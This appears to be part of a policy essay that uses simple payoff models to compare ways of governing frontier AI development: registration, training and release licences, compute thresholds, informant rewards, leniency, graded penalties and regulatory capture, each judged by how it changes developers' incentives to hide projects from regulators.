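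Limits on licence holders can also make cheating more valuable, because a secret project gains more ground on rivals that have stopped than on rivals still advancing. If compliance is worth 4 and the value of the capability rises from 10 to 12, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 31% to 41%. Such limits require licence holders to give something up and let outsiders confirm that they have. O'Keefe doubts that governments would police their own AI projects as strictly as private ones, and expects some to be lenient with favoured companies.

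### Registration without permission

A government can require every large developer to register who it is, where its chips are and what it plans to train, without requiring approval. Since the work is lawful, a developer that registers keeps the full value of 10, minus the burden of the paperwork. Hiding is worth at most 7, even if nobody is looking. The developer should therefore register unless that burden is greater than 3.

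*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes an argument that suits a register, though it doesn't propose one as such. Officials and researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, so Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is arguably to give the public and policymakers better evidence. Registration provides some of that evidence without excluding any developers.

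A register also gives a government no power to stop a company that it learns might be about to train something dangerous. Anyone who obtains the register can see where the data centres are. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that Iran had declared. If a developer would lose the capability and suffer the usual penalty of 5 whenever someone used the register against it, registering is worth 10 minus 15 times the chance of that happening. Unregistered work is worth 3.16 when enforcers would discover 40% of it in time, so the developer registers only if it thinks the chance of the register being used against it is below about 46%. Most companies have no reason to expect an air strike, but they may worry that a government will later use the register to enforce a ban.

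Hendrycks and colleagues argue that openness can protect a project by lowering the risk of sabotage and pre-emptive attack. That is plausible when rivals might attack because they fear the worst, but accurate information won't reassure a rival that objects to what the project is really doing.

### Licensing training or licensing release

If only release requires a licence, a developer that is refused one can still use its model internally, where the authorities may have no right to inspect it. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected the June 2026 restrictions to widen the gap between public models and those inside the companies, because the restrictions slowed releases but not training.

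Restricting release also reduces what a developer loses by keeping a model to itself. In Hyperdimensional, Ball explains that companies recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. The company in the earlier example expected 8 units of value from sales and 2 from internal use. If a delay halves the value of its sales, the company would lose 4 of 6 units by keeping the model secret, instead of 8 of 10.

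A training licence takes effect sooner. *Certified Safe* proposes that a company planning a run above a large compute threshold first submit details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of its abilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would monitor the run and agree with the company on what the finished model had to demonstrate. The company would then run the tests, and the regulator would set the conditions of release. This raises d for declared projects, and also r, because officials can halt a run before there is a finished model to copy.

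Requiring a licence for training makes unlicensed training an offence, which gives excluded developers something to conceal. A government could avoid much of this by requiring developers to register training runs and to get a licence only for release or extensive internal use. It would still have to enforce the rule on internal use, and *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned deployment first among the five main challenges for its own scheme.

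### Thresholds that change

The threshold determines how many developers the regime excludes. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP left unchanged for five years would come to allow models that would need about 140 times that much compute with today's methods. A government worried about a fixed level of dangerous capability would therefore have to keep lowering the limit. It would then exclude more developers and have to look for smaller clusters, so d would fall. A government concerned only with the newest models could raise the limit as computing got cheaper. Developers of older kinds of model would then need no licence and have no reason to hide, but those capabilities would become lawful for everyone.

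Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators can keep a compute threshold useful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved by spending more time on each question rather than through a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed runs and the compute used to write training material. Companies could exploit each decision to stay just under the threshold.

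One proposal is to regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, similarly advised the White House in May to review developers instead of individual models. Regulating the company would help expose a hidden model inside a well-known developer, because the rules would cover everything the company did. It would do little to find an unknown laboratory, because nobody reports its spending.

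Any change to the limit also needs advance notice, because a developer halfway through a lawful training run when the limit drops has to abandon its investment or finish in secret. But if the notice is too long, developers may rush to finish runs before the lower limit takes effect.

### Rewards for informants

Rewards and legal protection for informants raise d. In the earlier example, each of 200 people had a 0.1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year. Tripling that chance would raise the probability that at least one of them reports it from 18% to 45%, which is enough to deter the developer when B is 4 but not when B is 2.

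*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. Informants receive 10–30% of the money collected when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 and turned down 275 others, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The total was $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*.

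The commission received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two people sent over 14,000 of the 24,980 tips that National Law Review reports for 2024. Excluding theirs, tips rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000. Over the same period the commission's enforcement actions fell by nearly 22%, to 456, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*. People were evidently still willing to report, but tips don't deter fraud unless investigators follow them up. We also can't tell from these figures how many frauds the programme prevented.

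A share of the fine is a poor reward for exposing a state's secret AI project, because the state won't pay the fine. Even under the securities programme, one informant who greatly helped an investigation received no payment because the government had collected nothing by then. An AI programme would need its own fund and fixed rewards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests asylum for informants and their families, which may matter more than money to someone in a state laboratory. Large fixed rewards would attract false reports, and a false report about a nuclear-armed rival could do more harm than one in a securities case.

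### Leniency for those who confess

Under cartel law, the first company to confess to price-fixing and hand over the evidence can usually escape punishment, while the others are penalised. The securities programme offers offenders a weaker incentive to come forward. In 2025 the commission reduced four awards because the informants had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, but it still paid them.

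Leniency is most useful when a secret project depends on partners with different interests, such as a laboratory, a chip dealer and the owner of a data centre. If enforcers would find 40% of such projects on their own and there is an independent 25% chance that a partner confesses in time, the chance of discovery is 55%. Covert development is then worth 1.72, which is less than compliance. Leniency has less effect on a state project, where everyone works for the same government and a foreign promise of immunity is worth little to someone who can't leave.

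If a covert developer could regain the full benefits of compliance by confessing, it would lose only 1.16 by doing so, instead of 5.16. It would then have reason to report many more of the accidents it is now better off hiding.

Immunity encourages cheating if a developer can claim it just before being caught. If, in half of the cases where enforcers would have stopped it, a developer could confess just beforehand without penalty and then enjoy the benefits of compliance, covert work would be worth 7 − 6.8d. Enforcers would have to discover 74% of secret projects to deter such work, up from 52%. Full immunity should therefore go only to a developer that confesses before enforcers begin investigating it.

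### Penalties that fit the breach

If every breach carries the maximum penalty, a developer that has already committed a small breach has no reason to stop there. For example, a company might exceed its permitted compute, perhaps by accident, and then see that it could go on to build a full frontier model. The table assumes a 32% chance of being stopped. The small breach is worth 3 in secret and the large one is worth 7.

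| Penalties | Stop at the small breach | Go on to the large breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for either breach | −1.16 | 1.56 |
| 1 for the small breach, 10 for the large | 1.72 | 1.56 |

A company that has already broken the rules does better to continue under the uniform penalty, but stops under the graded one. A company that hasn't yet broken them does better to comply under either penalty, because compliance is worth 2.

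Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company that had broken the law slightly would have little left to lose, because dissolution can't be made milder for a minor violation. Courts would have more discretion over the bill's prison terms.

Grading penalties by the size of the breach has drawbacks. Companies may treat a small fine as the price of exceeding the limit, or may pass off a large project as a small one. Investigators therefore have to establish both that a breach happened and how large it was.

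### Insiders and the rules

Companies inside a regime have an interest in standards that their competitors can't meet. Such regulatory capture lowers B for everyone outside. The White House previewed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models to selected technology companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly not invited, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), more than 25 organisations from left and right then asked for the framework's publication and warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

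The same companies are helping to shape a second set of standards. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary safety accord signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies committed to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat".

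So far there is more evidence of opportunity for capture than of capture itself. Nobody outside the accord has to meet its standards to release a model. The administration also planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). And the largest companies don't always want more restriction. For example, OpenAI objected to making government approval of access the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The risk of capture would increase if Congress turned these private standards into conditions for a licence. Publishing the standards, letting outsiders appeal against them, and having people with no stake in a licence write them would each limit that risk.

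### An open licence, a closed tier with benefits and an equal ban

Opening a licence to everyone who qualifies increases the number of projects that could go wrong. Its effect on total risk depends on how many hidden projects it eliminates. The table extends the earlier example of ten would-be developers, again with invented numbers. A licensed project counts as 1 unit of risk and a hidden one as m units.

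| Design | Licensed | Give up | Hidden | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed tier without benefits | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 + 2m |
| Open licence | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 + m |
| Closed tier with benefits | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 + m |
| Equal ban | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3m |

The open licence is safer than the plain closed tier only if a hidden project is more than three times as dangerous as a licensed one. A closed tier with benefits is safer than the open licence whatever this ratio is, provided that its benefits persuade as many developers not to hide as the open licence does. This is harder to achieve with companies that want to sell their own models than with states that mainly want to use AI. The equal ban is safer than the closed tier with benefits only if a hidden project is less than one and a half times as dangerous as a licensed one.

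The ban's result depends heavily on the assumption that three developers would continue in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally estimates that criminalising such research would cut the total effort to about 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If only one developer continued, the ban would have the lowest total risk in the table for any value of m.

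| | Open licence | Closed tier with benefits | Equal ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection needed in the model | 31%, with an even chance of a licence | 31–52%, depending on what a cheat can keep | 41–60%, if the capability is worth 12 and compliance 4 or 2 |
| Number of lawful frontier projects | Highest | Low | None |
| Skill for a later breakout | Licence holders gain it lawfully | Recipients may gain it from chips, weights and training | Existing staff and chips remain |
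| Exposure of sites | Regulators hold a list of every licensed site | Members know where licensed projects and shared chips are | Inspectors still need a list of large data centres |
| Influence of insiders | They can lobby for costly standards | They also decide who receives what | They have no licence to protect until someone drafts the terms for ending the ban |

These designs suit different outsiders. A company that could meet a safety standard has the most to gain from an open licence. A state without a frontier developer may prefer guaranteed access to a licence it could never afford to use. A rival power that fears the licence holders may reject both, because both let the holders keep advancing. An equal ban would address that fear, but it requires the most detection, and a rival power's secret projects are the hardest to find.
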